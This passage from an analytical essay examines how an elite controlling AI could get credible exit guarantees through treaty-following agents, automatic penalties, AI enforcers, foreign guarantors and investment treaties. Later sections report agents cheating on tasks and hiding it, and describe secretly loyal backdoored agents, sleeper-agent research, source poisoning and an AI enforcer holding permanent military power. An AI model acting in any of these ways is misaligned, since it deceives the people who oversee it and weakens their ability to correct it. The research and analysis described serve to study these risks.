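3. If the text leaves room for doubt, it consults whatever other sources the agreement allows, such as a tribunal's rulings, and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates the chance that the action would be a breach, and compares this with the level of legal risk that the agreement accepts.
5. If the chance is too high, it refuses and may suggest another way to reach the goal. Otherwise it goes ahead.

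Suppose a guarantee forbids the successor from seizing a former executive's property, and a minister orders an AI agent to freeze the executive's accounts for six months during a tax inquiry. The agent might estimate a 30 per cent chance that a tribunal would call this a seizure. If the guarantee allows at most a 10 per cent risk of a breach, the agent refuses, and perhaps offers to request the bank records instead.

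A full legal analysis of every action would be slow and expensive, so the agent could analyse only orders that look doubtful, reuse earlier analyses, or ask a specialist legal agent.

Maas and Olasunkanmi treat the agreement's text as a fixed limit on what a treaty-following agent will do, whether or not the agent respects the agreement or fears punishment. The agent would refuse to help its operator break the promise even when the gain exceeded the expected penalty. An agent that was merely loyal and clever would apply the test G ≤ q × F on its operator's behalf, and would help break the promise as soon as the gain exceeded that penalty.

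### A guarantee inside one country

The reluctance of police and officials to act against a former elite gives it some protection, which automation takes away. According to Maas and Olasunkanmi, ordinary loyal agents would be more compliant than people because they have no moral objections, are less likely to leak to the press, and don't worry about prison or their careers. Treaty-following agents could restore the protection by refusing to breach the guarantee. In the earlier example, prosecuting the former president was worth 2 to the new leader. If police and prosecution agents refused to help, and assembling enough human investigators cost 3, the new leader would have no reason to prosecute even without a bond.

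But the agents would have to follow the guarantee, not just the law. In Senegal, a law-following agent would have carried out the new majority's statute narrowing the amnesty until the Constitutional Council struck it down. To protect a former elite from a hostile parliament, the successor's agents would have to refuse legal orders. This weakens one of the main arguments for law-following AI, that elected legislatures made the rules the agents obey.

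Treaties also get their legal force from the consent of states, and a retired elite isn't a state. The design could still work technically, since an agent can follow any text. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that companies could bind their agents to a shared code in much the same way, although the code wouldn't be law.

A successor could also divide a breach into small steps. For example, one agent compiles a former executive's travel records, a second flags her accounts, a third drafts a warrant, and a human officer makes the arrest. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that each agent in a team might judge its own part lawful and attribute the breach to another. Fearon and Francois made a similar point about governments that break promises gradually. If each step carries a 5 per cent risk of breach and the limit for each step is 10 per cent, the agents will approve all of them. To assess the steps' combined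 effect, the agents would need to see one another's work.

AI agents can uphold some promises by refusing orders, such as orders to arrest someone or take their shares. But refusal isn't enough to pay a pension or deliver the new chips that keep a former elite's share of compute from shrinking. For those promises, agents need standing authority to spend public money, even if the current finance minister objects.

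Maas and Olasunkanmi's boldest claim is that treaty-following AI could produce "nearly irrevocable" commitments to share the benefits of AI or protect investors. They have in mind a country that lags in AI and is offered a share of the leader's future gains, but fears that the leader will stop paying once the gap is too wide for it to object. The gap matters less if the agents that run the leader's economy won't help it stop paying. A former elite is in much the same position, and would want something close to investor protection. But Maas and Olasunkanmi say only that this is potentially possible, and they think today's agents are too brittle for it. Most treaties also let a party withdraw, and an agent that followed such a treaty faithfully would stop refusing to help end the payments once the withdrawal took effect.

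### Who decides what the words mean

Judges read Chile's amnesty decree in opposite ways in 1990 and 2006, though its wording had not changed. AI agents would also have to interpret wording that can be read in different ways. By default, they could use the 1969 Vienna Convention's rules for interpreting treaties. Under these rules, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter also considers the parties' later agreements and practice, and other relevant rules of international law. If the result is still obscure or absurd, the interpreter can turn to the records of the negotiations.

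These rules could easily undo an exit guarantee. An agent looking for relevant international law would find the Inter-American Court's rulings against amnesties for grave crimes, and might correctly conclude that it should carry out the arrest. In Argentina in 2005, such an agent could well have sided with the Supreme Court against the officers.

The Vienna Convention lets the parties give words a special meaning, so negotiators could define "seizure" or "custody" precisely and limit which outside sources count. AI agents can read very long documents, so agreements could be much more detailed than people could use. Maas and Olasunkanmi caution that a longer text leaves more room for contradictions.

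They also suggest a human tribunal that could rule on hypothetical cases in advance and whose rulings the agents must follow. Before an exit, the two sides could put thousands of hypothetical orders to the agents, compare the answers, and send the disputed ones to the tribunal. This would show the elite what protection it was getting far more clearly than an amnesty law did. But a tribunal with the power to correct the agents could also change its mind later, as Chile's Supreme Court did.

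The agents might also favour the government that deploys them. A government lawyer usually looks for a defensible reading of a treaty that suits the government, rather than the most impartial one. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would deploy agents that ignored their interests altogether. AI systems also tend to tell users what they want to hear, so an agent might reach a minister's preferred reading without being asked to.

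Lack of legal skill is probably not the main obstacle to using AI systems for this work. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written briefs in the 2025 Jessup competition, a leading contest in international law. The briefs received average to superior scores, some nearly perfect, though judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades in law school exams in 2025, while a 2022 model had earned no better than a B. AI systems have improved a great deal since those tests.

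It can be hard to know whether an agent's written reasoning is what produced its answer. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked AI models about customary international law, which depends on what states do and believe they must do. The models described the correct method and gave plausible answers. Further questioning showed that they had searched the general literature, including reports by non-profits, and hadn't applied the method. More skilled agents could make this problem worse, because a very good lawyer can justify a breach in a way that no human reviewer can fault.

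The sources can also be manipulated. In 2025 researchers found that a pro-Russian network of websites was publishing up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives from the network at least 33 per cent of the time. A successor that wanted a narrower guarantee could flood the record with documents suggesting that everyone had always read it narrowly. The agents would be safer if they consulted only an archive that both sides had approved.

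An AI judge could take the tribunal's place. Leskelä, whose jointly built arbitrator was discussed under escrow, distinguishes a system that only checks whether parties mean to keep their commitments from one that also punishes them. The first is easier to accept, because each party only has to believe that it benefits from being able to make credible promises. But it may be very hard to build. Researchers know the complete wiring of a worm with 302 neurons but, as Leskelä notes, still mostly can't explain what it does. An arbitrator might be equally unable to explain a large AI system, even one much less capable than itself. It would probably have to rely partly on the system's history and on inconsistencies in its behaviour, as a human judge does with a witness.

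### Penalties that trigger themselves

Patell and Guest, who proposed placing chips in escrow abroad, also describe a penalty with no custodian for a successor to bribe. Under automatic degradation, important assets lock or break down when a system detects a breach. Their example is a switch that cuts the power to military data centres if the United States launches a first strike. In an exit, a fifth of the successor's data centres might shut down for three months if a protected person spent more than thirty days in custody.

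Patell and Guest also discuss active shields, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler. These are weapons with built-in limits that prevent or restrict their use for attack. A missile might arm itself only after detecting an attack on its own country, or disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. The locks that stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation are a modest precedent, though they restrain individuals and not the state that owns the weapon.

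The limit on location is easier to build than the one on attack, because the weapon only has to determine its own position. A successor's police robots could be similarly barred from the homes of former rulers. This limit would be hard to trick, but it would protect people only while they were at home.

Shields reassure the other side only if it can confirm that the limits are real and that no one can remove them. Systems with these limits must also make up a large enough part of the state's forces. If half of the successor's police robots had no limits, the successor would use those instead.

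Both designs can be deceived. A government that wanted to unlock a shield would fake an attack on itself. Someone who wanted to trigger automatic degradation would fake a breach, possibly without the successor's involvement. A foreign rival could forge an arrest record to black out the country's data centres. A member of the old elite who had quarrelled with the new government could commit a crime the guarantee doesn't cover and hope that the system mistakes the arrest for a breach.

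### The Iran snapback

The closest thing to an automatic penalty between states was the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under a Security Council resolution, any participant could notify the Council that another was seriously violating the deal. UN sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's allies couldn't block the sanctions. Patell and Guest cite the snapback as a precedent for automatic degradation.

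In August 2020, the United States tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran through the nuclear deal's snapback mechanism. But it had left the deal in 2018, and thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members objected, most of them because they no longer considered the United States a participant. The United States declared that the sanctions were back in force, and almost every other country ignored the declaration.

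Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025. A vote to keep the sanctions lifted failed on 19 September, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, and the European Union and Britain restored their own measures within days. Iran, Russia and China said the three European countries had no right to use the mechanism, and declared in October that the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal had expired.

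The rule worked as its drafters intended, but the penalty still depended on other governments. Sanctions take effect when customs officers inspect cargo and banks refuse payments, and China, the main buyer of Iran's oil, didn't accept that it had to enforce them. Cutting the power to a data centre needs less cooperation, but the successor's engineers could reconnect it unless the equipment destroys itself or is somewhere they can't reach.

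### False alarms

An automatic penalty can also punish a government that has kept its word. Suppose the system has a 1 per cent chance each year of triggering when nobody has broken the guarantee. The chance of at least one wrongful penalty is then about 18 per cent over 20 years (1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>) and 33 per cent over 40 years, a period that a former executive might well live through. Reducing the 20-year figure to 1 per cent would require a yearly error rate of about 0.05 per cent, or one false alarm every 2,000 years on average.

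A wrongful penalty could also end the guarantee. If the system has permanently destroyed the assets that the successor stood to lose, the successor can then make arrests without further penalty.

Here are three ways to reduce the risk, with the same 1 per cent error as a starting point:

| Safeguard | Chance of a wrongful penalty in 20 years | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 per cent | |
| Two of three AI judges must agree, and their errors are independent | 0.6 per cent | Models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes |
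| People review each alarm for thirty days and catch nine false ones in ten | 2 per cent | The successor has thirty days to disconnect the system |
| The penalty is a temporary lock | 18 per cent, but the damage is smaller | It also deters less |

Patell and Guest see the same dilemma in the Security Council's power to stop a snapback. If someone can halt the penalty, a powerful state may find a way to make them do it, but if nobody can, a mistake could be disastrous.

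### An enforcer with weapons

All these designs leave the successor in control of its police and army. A more radical proposal is to give an AI system enough force to impose the settlement on everyone, including the government.

The argument for using AI to enforce a settlement starts with why countries go to war. Because fighting is costly, both sides would nearly always prefer some settlement to war, even when one is much stronger. They often can't reach one because a side that disarms has to trust the other not to take advantage. People inside a country can rely on contracts because the state punishes those who break them, and the American states went further by handing much of their military power to a federal government. Rival powers have never had an institution they trusted that much. An AI system with control of weapons might be able to follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely, which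 no human institution can guarantee. By the time such a system exists, leaders might already rely on AI to run their armies and economies, so giving it this role could seem a smaller step than it does now.

The first agreements might cover only a few weapons, but they could grow. A party that is content with a settlement would rather put force permanently out of everyone's reach than leave the settlement open to challenge. A single AI system might therefore end up with most of the world's military power and never give it up.

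One objection is that the parties couldn't trust the enforcer. Inspecting an AI model's weights doesn't reveal how it will behave, someone could sabotage a jointly trained system, and every method of checking needs to be checked in turn. Supporters answer that the parties need only enough confidence to prefer the agreement to the alternative. That is a good answer for two countries on the brink of war, but a weaker one for an AI-controlling elite that faces little risk of an uprising, because that elite could stay in power comfortably without an agreement.

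Critics also doubt that the bargain would come in time. As the stakes rise, each side may decide that it can't risk losing everything and strike before anyone has built an AI system to enforce it. Supporters accept that rapid change makes promises harder to trust, but think it would also put more pressure on everyone to negotiate. Nobody has shown which effect would be stronger.

The terms would also reflect who held power when the parties signed. If the AI systems that negotiated were loyal to a few leaders and not to their countries, those leaders could take everyone else's property and make the arrangement permanent. This danger, which supporters also acknowledge, would be acute in an exit because the elite would negotiate with the strongest AI systems and the public might have none. An enforcer that could overpower an elected government would have final authority over every question the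 settlement covered, which would limit what later majorities could decide.

### How reliable current systems are

Recent tests suggest that some AI agents follow rules fairly well, and others hardly at all. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

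InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent.

Gray Swan didn't test whether agents would help a government break an agreement, so these rates may not apply. If the best of them did, a government that gave its agents 5,000 sensitive orders a year would see about 40 failures. Failures could be more common than in the test, where the problem was the agents' own shortcuts, because in an exit the agents' operator might spend years looking for a wording they wouldn't refuse.

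According to a July 2026 CyberScoop report, the UK AI Security Institute found that models that cheated often failed to acknowledge it, and that fewer than half said it was wrong when a user challenged them. More capable models weren't more likely to cheat, and the researchers thought training methods explained the differences. This is mildly encouraging, because developers can change how they train a model. It also means a successor couldn't assume that a more capable agent would be more faithful.

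Outside reviewers have had limited means of checking what developers say. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the conclusion was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

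An AI enforcer would need to be extremely capable, so a safety argument based on limited ability wouldn't cover it. Jurkovic and colleagues also worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing. Inspectors of an exit settlement would need much stronger rights, and the two sides would have to agree on them before the handover.

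Reading a model's internal workings directly would be a better test than watching its behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team, which develops ways to do this, said in December 2026 that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce. It saw more promise in tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and the company already used monitors based on them. But the team didn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

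### Who trained the enforcer

An AI-controlling elite that builds the agents it hands over could train them to stay secretly loyal. These agents would behave normally until they encountered a cue, such as a phrase or a date, and would then serve their former owner. Like a back door, this hidden loyalty would let the elite keep much of its strength after the exit.

Researchers have built models that work somewhat like this. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic trained a model to write secure code if its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws if they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams a model with a concealed objective and asked them to identify it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed.

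A successor should therefore insist on receiving the training data and records as well as the weights. Even then, the 2025 result may overstate the chance of finding a hidden objective, since the people who planted that one weren't hiding it to keep power. Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment in its own models as low, but it was trying to prevent such sabotage. In an exit, the people in charge of the training would have a reason to attempt it.

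Once the elite has handed over the weights, it has the opposite worry, that the successor could remove the guarantee from its police and tax agents soon after taking office. Patell and Guest note that whoever has the weights can cheaply retrain a model to stop refusing particular requests. The successor could do this unless the hardware ran only versions that both sides had signed.

Training the agents jointly would help with both worries, but the elite's engineers would know the systems far better than the successor's, and could more easily hide something even with both sides watching. Foreign experts could make up for some of this gap in knowledge if the elite let them in early enough.

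The agents would also have to be replaced many times during a former ruler's life. Unless each generation passes the guarantee on to the next, the ruler's successor can wait for a new model and train it without the restriction. Suppose a new generation arrives every six months and each handover has a 98 per cent chance of preserving the guarantee. The chance that the guarantee survives 20 years, or 40 handovers, is 0.98<sup>40</sup>, about 45 per cent.

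Patell and Guest consider training each AI system to help build a successor only if that successor will carry the same guarantee and require it of its own successors. They expect this to be extremely difficult. It would also be dangerous, because it would deliberately remove some of people's ability to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong. The same technique could make a malicious goal just as permanent. Maas and Olasunkanmi add that a model would need wide access and authority to police its own replacement, which few states would grant and which a misaligned model could abuse.

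They instead suggest keeping the check outside the models. Every government agent would connect regularly to a certified server, which could compare samples of the agent's legal reasoning with an independent agent's conclusions, or block forbidden actions directly. The government could then replace its models without building the check into each new one. But the successor could still run agents that never connected to the server, and whoever operated the server would control what the guarantee meant in practice.

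## Outside guarantors and foreign refuge

An outside guarantor is a state, court or organisation that promises to enforce an exit guarantee without being a party to it. An elite that has given up power can no longer punish a breach, whereas a foreign government could still cut off trade, seize assets or send troops twenty years later. But the guarantor's promise is time-inconsistent too. Once the old rulers have gone quietly, the guarantor has the peaceful handover it wanted, and punishing the successor government would cost money and damage a useful relationship.

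Suppose a successor would gain 2 by prosecuting a former president, but a neighbouring state has promised to respond with sanctions that would make the successor lose 5. The neighbour would also lose 3 in trade if it imposed the sanctions. Its present government would still impose them, because it would lose 4 in credibility by doing nothing, but a later government that valued the same credibility at 2 would not.

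Suppose the neighbour holds an election every four years and has a 90 per cent chance of remaining willing to act after each one. The chance that it stays willing for 20 years is then 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 per cent. In the test G ≤ q × F, the expected penalty is 0.59 × 5, or about 3, which still deters the prosecution. After 40 years the expected penalty is about 1.7, which is too low to deter it.

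A credible guarantor therefore needs a stake in the outcome, the ability to punish violations severely enough to deter them, and a reason to keep its word after its own government changes. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, gives a similar list for civil wars: an interest such as investments or an alliance, enough force to punish whichever side cheats, and a visible sign of resolve, such as troops already in place. Walter's list doesn't include a reason to keep the promise after a change of government, probably because those guarantors mainly had to protect the two sides while they disarmed, whereas a retired elite needs protection for life.

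### Walter's evidence from civil wars

Both sides in a civil war usually have to disband their armies to settle it, so each loses the means to punish cheating just as it starts to comply. Walter studied 41 civil wars fought between 1940 and 1990 to see whether outside guarantees made a difference:

| | Negotiated settlement | Victory for one side |
|---|---|---|
| Outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| No outside guarantee | 2 | 33 |

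The guarantees ranged from a public promise by Ethiopia's emperor, Haile Selassie, to protect Sudanese rebels, to more than 10,000 soldiers in Lebanon. Only the wars in Colombia and Yemen were settled without a guarantee, and the parties there had no organised armies of their own to disband. Guarantees predicted settlement much better than the war's length, death toll, ethnic divisions or the presence of a mediator.

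Because outside states might offer guarantees only where peace is already likely, Walter looked separately at the 17 wars in which the sides negotiated. All six with a guarantee ended in a settlement, compared with two of the other eleven. In Uganda in 1985, the sides agreed on how to share power and combine their armies, but the deal collapsed after Britain and Canada declined to join a peacekeeping force. Six cases are still too few to rule out the possibility that guarantors chose the most promising negotiations.

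The way Walter counted guarantees is a bigger problem. Walter counted massive ground forces as a guarantee if they brought peace, which builds success into the definition. Chad's 1979 accord came with a promise of an African peacekeeping force, but the force failed to arrive on time, and Walter counted the war as one without a guarantee. In Laos and Vietnam, outside forces left after the agreements and fighting resumed. If these three cases count as failed guarantees, the success rate falls from six out of six to six out of nine. The lower figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to give up power, because at that point they have only a promise.

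Some of the successes were also short-lived. A coup deposed Haile Selassie in 1974, and Sudan's president dissolved the southern regional government in 1983, which helped restart the war. Lebanon's 1976 settlement counts as a success, although fighting continued on and off until 1990.

Walter's later book, *Committing to Peace*, covers wars up to 1992 and again finds that few ended in a settlement without active outside help. Other researchers doubt that outside force mattered so much. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* puts more weight on former enemies coming to accept liberal political rules. Nicaragua's guarantee, for instance, was only 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers.

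Dwyer (2017) points out in *Window for Peace* that guarantors don't always deliver what they promise, and that similar guarantees can have different results. The United Nations agreed to monitor demobilisation in both Angola in 1991 and Mozambique in 1992. Mozambique then had about twenty years of peace, while Angola went back to war. Even a promise to use force may fail. In 1998, West African states promised to enforce a peace agreement in Guinea-Bissau, but the military junta that had signed it overthrew the president in May 1999.

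Zimbabwe is the closest of Walter's cases to an exit guarantee for a small, rich elite. In 1979 white Rhodesians agreed to majority rule in return for a fifth of the seats in the lower house of parliament, control of the air force, and the right to keep British citizenship. The new constitution protected the seats for seven years and restricted land seizures for ten. Britain's 1,200 Commonwealth troops stayed only until the new government took office. Parliament abolished the seats in 1987, and from 2000 the government took most white-owned farms, usually without paying for the land. Britain objected but didn't stop the seizures. Many of the farmers could still move to Britain because they had British citizenship.

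### Taylor, Jammeh and Hasina

A country that offers refuge makes a narrower promise than a guarantor does. It only has to refuse to hand someone over, not control what the successor does at home. The host may still come to regret the promise.

In June 2003 a UN-backed court in Sierra Leone made public its charges against Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, for his part in Sierra Leone's civil war. Rebels were also closing in on his capital. President Olusegun Obasanjo of Nigeria offered him asylum if he left office and stayed out of politics. Taylor resigned on 11 August and moved to a villa in the Nigerian city of Calabar. Obasanjo refused to send him to the court, but said he would consider a request from an elected Liberian government.

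Ellen Johnson Sirleaf became Liberia's elected president in January 2006 and, under pressure from the United States, made that request in March. On 25 March Nigeria announced that Liberia could take Taylor into custody. He disappeared from the villa, and Nigerian police caught him near the Cameroonian border on 29 March, the day Obasanjo was to meet President George W. Bush in Washington. The court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

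Nigeria's President Obasanjo made the promise and later gave it up himself. Liberia's war was over, so Nigeria had little to gain by continuing to protect Taylor, and doing so would have angered both Liberia and the United States. An elite that accepts refuge should therefore look closely at the exceptions. Obasanjo's exception seemed harmless in 2003 because Liberia had no elected government, even though Taylor's exit was meant to produce one.

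Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled Gambia since 1994, lost an election in December 2016, conceded, and then changed his mind. West African states sent troops, and on 21 January 2017 he left for Equatorial Guinea. The same day, the West African bloc ECOWAS, the African Union and the United Nations jointly declared that they would work with Gambia's new government to ensure Jammeh's security and rights, prevent the seizure of his lawful property, and allow him to return when he chose.

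The new president, Adama Barrow, had not helped write the declaration. His government obtained a freeze on Jammeh's assets in May 2017, and a commission of inquiry later found that Jammeh had taken at least $362 million of public money. The word "lawfully" in the declaration had left the government plenty of room to pursue his assets. The declaration had also never promised him immunity, and in December 2024 ECOWAS, one of his guarantors, agreed to create a special court for crimes committed under his rule.

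The host kept its part of the bargain for much longer. President Teodoro Obiang, who has ruled Equatorial Guinea since 1979, said in 2018 that he would protect Jammeh, and his government had still not handed him over when ECOWAS approved the court. Obiang faced little domestic pressure to hand him over. This suggests that, at least while he is alive, a long-serving dictator may be a more dependable host than an elected government.

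Sheikh Hasina, the former prime minister of Bangladesh, had no exit agreement. She fled to India in August 2024 after a student-led uprising toppled her government. In November 2025 a Bangladeshi court sentenced her to death in her absence for ordering a crackdown on the protesters. India has sheltered her since she fled, but has not publicly committed to doing so permanently. Bangladesh requested her extradition under a 2013 treaty. The treaty lets India refuse requests it considers politically motivated or not made in good faith, according to IANS's *Hasina’s announcement to return to Bangladesh revives debate on ICT trial* (2026).

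The treaty lets India protect Hasina but doesn't oblige it to. Devi (2026), in *Will India Extradite Sheikh Hasina?*, inferred that India wanted guarantees of her safety and a fair trial, assurances that nobody would use Bangladeshi territory for activities hostile to India, and an inclusive democratic process in Bangladesh. If so, India might hand her over as part of a wider bargain with Bangladesh.

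By November 2026 Hasina planned to return to Bangladesh on 16 December. Bangladesh refused her a passport and insisted on extradition, while India said a citizen's voluntary return was a separate matter (*India says Hasina's plan to return to Bangladesh is ‘separate from extradition’*, 2026). Bangladesh's law minister had said his government had completed its legal steps and the decision was India's (Outlook India, *Sheikh Hasina Extradition*, 2026). On 6 December India was still reviewing the request, and at least 17 people had reportedly died in violence since she announced her return (Arab News, *Bangladesh, India locked in standoff over ex-Prime Minister Hasina’s return*, 2026).

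### Fewer safe places to go

Leaders who presided over mass atrocities once went into exile about as often as other leaders. Since 1998 they have been about six times less likely to do so, according to the political scientist Daniel Krcmaric's research, summarised in OpenGlobalRights' *Leaders, exile, and the dilemmas of international justice*. That year, governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court, and British police arrested Augusto Pinochet. Ferdinand Marcos had found refuge in Hawaii and Idi Amin in Saudi Arabia, but later rulers had to consider whether a friendly host might eventually hand them over for trial.

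A before-and-after comparison can mistake some other change for the effect of international justice. Krcmaric's *The Price of Justice* partly addresses this by treating Pinochet's arrest as a shock to other leaders' expectations, since it was plausibly unconnected with events in their own countries. This approach can't fully separate the effect of the arrest from that of the agreement to create the International Criminal Court, but both would have made exile look riskier.

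Krcmaric sees a dilemma in these results. A ruler who can't retire safely abroad has more reason to keep fighting, but one who knows this in advance has more reason not to commit atrocities. Rebel leaders may respond differently from rulers. *The Narrowing Path* (2024) follows rebel leaders from 1989 to 2017. It finds that those implicated in serious abuses became more likely to seek exile as their home governments became more exposed to international law, even though fewer countries were open to them.

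Some countries still offer refuge to fallen rulers. Krcmaric cited Bashar al-Assad of Syria as a ruler who preferred to hold on to power, but Assad fled to Russia in December 2024 when his army collapsed. Russia doesn't belong to the International Criminal Court and had supported him in the war. But the countries most willing to defy foreign courts may be the ones where a successor government would least want people who know how to build powerful AI to take refuge.

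An AI-controlling elite that had committed no atrocities would probably have more choice of host country. Its members could still be extradited for ordinary crimes such as fraud, but most extradition treaties cover only acts that are crimes in both countries. If the successor government made misusing AI a crime, a host without such a law could refuse to extradite them for it.

Hosts might even compete for these exiles. Taylor brought Nigeria mostly trouble, whereas engineers and executives who had built the most capable AI systems could help their host build its own. This gives the host a lasting reason to protect them, but it also gives the successor a reason to oppose the deal. Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch (2023) argue in *I'll Be Back?* that exiled rulers can destabilise the countries they left. An exile with a hidden copy of a model and a host willing to supply the chips might be much more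 dangerous than an ordinary deposed president. The successor could ask the host to admit inspectors, but the host might then have to reveal its own AI projects.

### Courts and treaties that protect property

Refuge abroad doesn't protect a data centre or company that stays behind, but an investment treaty might. In such a treaty, each state promises to treat the other's investors fairly and to compensate them if it takes their property. An investor who thinks the government has broken this promise can usually bring a claim before international arbitrators without going through that government's courts. If the government loses and won't pay, the investor can ask courts in other countries to seize its commercial property there, though embassies and most central bank reserves are normally exempt.

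*Foresti v. South Africa* shows how an investment treaty can affect a political settlement. South Africa signed such treaties with several European countries after apartheid. A mining law that took effect in 2004 replaced privately owned mineral rights with state licences, and the accompanying charter required mining companies to be 26 per cent owned by historically disadvantaged South Africans within ten years. Italian investors and a Luxembourg company that owned granite quarries in the country brought a claim under the treaties, arguing that these rules amounted to taking their property without proper compensation.

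The arbitrators never decided whether the rules broke the treaties. During the case, the government granted the investors new rights on easier terms. The investors would transfer 5 per cent of the business to employees and meet the rest of the requirement by processing more stone in South Africa. They then asked to drop the claim. In August 2010 the tribunal dismissed it for good and ordered them to pay €400,000 of the government's costs, a small part of the total.

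The investors obtained a concession without winning. It's hard to know how much the claim contributed, because the government could have granted the same terms for other reasons. South Africans who owned similar quarries had no treaty to invoke. In 2012 South Africa began ending its treaties with European countries. Investments made before a treaty ended kept their protection afterward, commonly for ten years or more, which gives an investor time to sell but wouldn't cover a former executive's whole retirement.

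An AI-controlling elite could gain the same protection by holding its companies through a foreign firm, but it would have to do this early. The tobacco company Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary and then challenged Australia's rules on cigarette packaging. A tribunal rejected the claim in 2015 because the dispute was already foreseeable when the company reorganised. An elite that waited until exit negotiations began would risk the same result.

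Compensation alone may be a weak deterrent to seizure, even if the elite has prepared well. Suppose a data centre is worth 100, a tribunal would award 100 for its seizure, and the elite has a 0.6 chance of winning and collecting the award. The successor gains 100 by seizing the data centre and expects to pay 60, so the guarantee is not self-enforcing. The same is true whenever the award equals the value taken and payment is uncertain. To deter seizure, the treaty needs an additional penalty, such as the loss of other foreign investment.

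Dutch farmers won about €8 million from Zimbabwe in 2009 under an investment treaty, and in 2015 another tribunal ordered Zimbabwe to return a Swiss and German family's farms or pay about $196 million. Zimbabwe left both awards unpaid for years. Farmers not covered by a treaty had turned to the court of the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc. The court ruled in their favour in 2008, but Zimbabwe ignored the ruling. The bloc's leaders suspended the court in 2010 and later decided that its replacement would hear only disputes between states.

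A treaty may protect some of the elite's wealth, but it won't keep the elite in control. Most investment treaties let a government take property for a public purpose if it pays compensation. This is an advantage for an exit, since the successor could buy a data centre it considered dangerous without breaking its promise.

### One guarantor or five

A single guarantor can act without consulting anybody, but the successor needs to win over only one government. Suppose instead that five countries are custodians of the successor's bond of 100, and that forfeiting it takes three votes. After a real breach, each loyal custodian independently has an 80 per cent chance of voting for forfeiture, while a custodian that has defected to the successor never votes for it.

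| Custodians that defect | Chance of forfeiture after a breach | Largest gain that the bond deters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 per cent | 94 |
| One | 82 per cent | 82 |
| Two | 51 per cent | 51 |
| Three | 0 | 0 |

A single loyal guarantor would be 80 per cent reliable. The group of five is therefore still about that reliable after one defection, whereas the defection of a sole guarantor would end the guarantee. But the protection weakens quickly with further defections, and a successor that has already won over two custodians needs only one more.

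A custodian might instead defect to the elite and vote for forfeiture whether or not the successor has done anything wrong. Forfeiture would then need only two more votes. If each of the other four custodians has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding a breach, the chance that the successor loses its bond unfairly rises from 0.12 to 1.4 per cent. That is still fairly low, but it is about twelve times as high, and the same dispute could come up every year.

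These figures are optimistic because allied governments often decide together, as several did when they froze Russia's reserves. Custodians also have a reason to wait for one another. If the successor punishes every country that votes against it, each custodian would prefer that three others cast those votes. A secret vote would make it harder for the successor to retaliate or to check that a bribe had worked.

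The rules also have to cover what happens when neither side gets three votes. If the bond returns to the successor automatically on a fixed date, the successor can recover it by delaying until then. If returning it also takes three votes, the successor can't recover the money during a deadlock, but even a successor that has kept its promise would depend on the custodians to get its money back.

A group of guarantors works best when at least one member has its own strong interest. Senegal almost surrounds Gambia and supplied much of the force that made Jammeh leave. In the Second Congo War, by contrast, Dwyer describes the Southern African Development Community as paralysed by divisions. Its members Zimbabwe, Angola and Namibia had sent troops to fight for the Congolese government, so it could hardly act as a neutral guarantor.

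### A guarantor for powerful AI

A guarantor that hosts part of the successor's chips, or holds a key needed to renew their licences, could punish a breach within days, without assembling an army or persuading banks to apply sanctions. The speed also makes the guarantee easier to believe, because the guarantor can act before the successor can bargain with it or the next election changes the guarantor's government.

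The same key would give the guarantor power over both sides. A host could threaten to cut off the successor's chips during an unrelated dispute, and it could also demand technical secrets from the former elite in exchange for continued protection. Lebanon had a similar experience with Syria, which supplied most of the troops that backed the 1976 settlement and didn't withdraw its forces until 2005.

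Negotiators could limit this power by letting the host suspend the chips for only thirty days and requiring three of five countries to approve any longer shutdown. The host could then respond quickly to an arrest but would have less power to blackmail the successor. The successor might also hold collateral from the host, such as shares in the host's state companies, which the host would forfeit if it misused the key.

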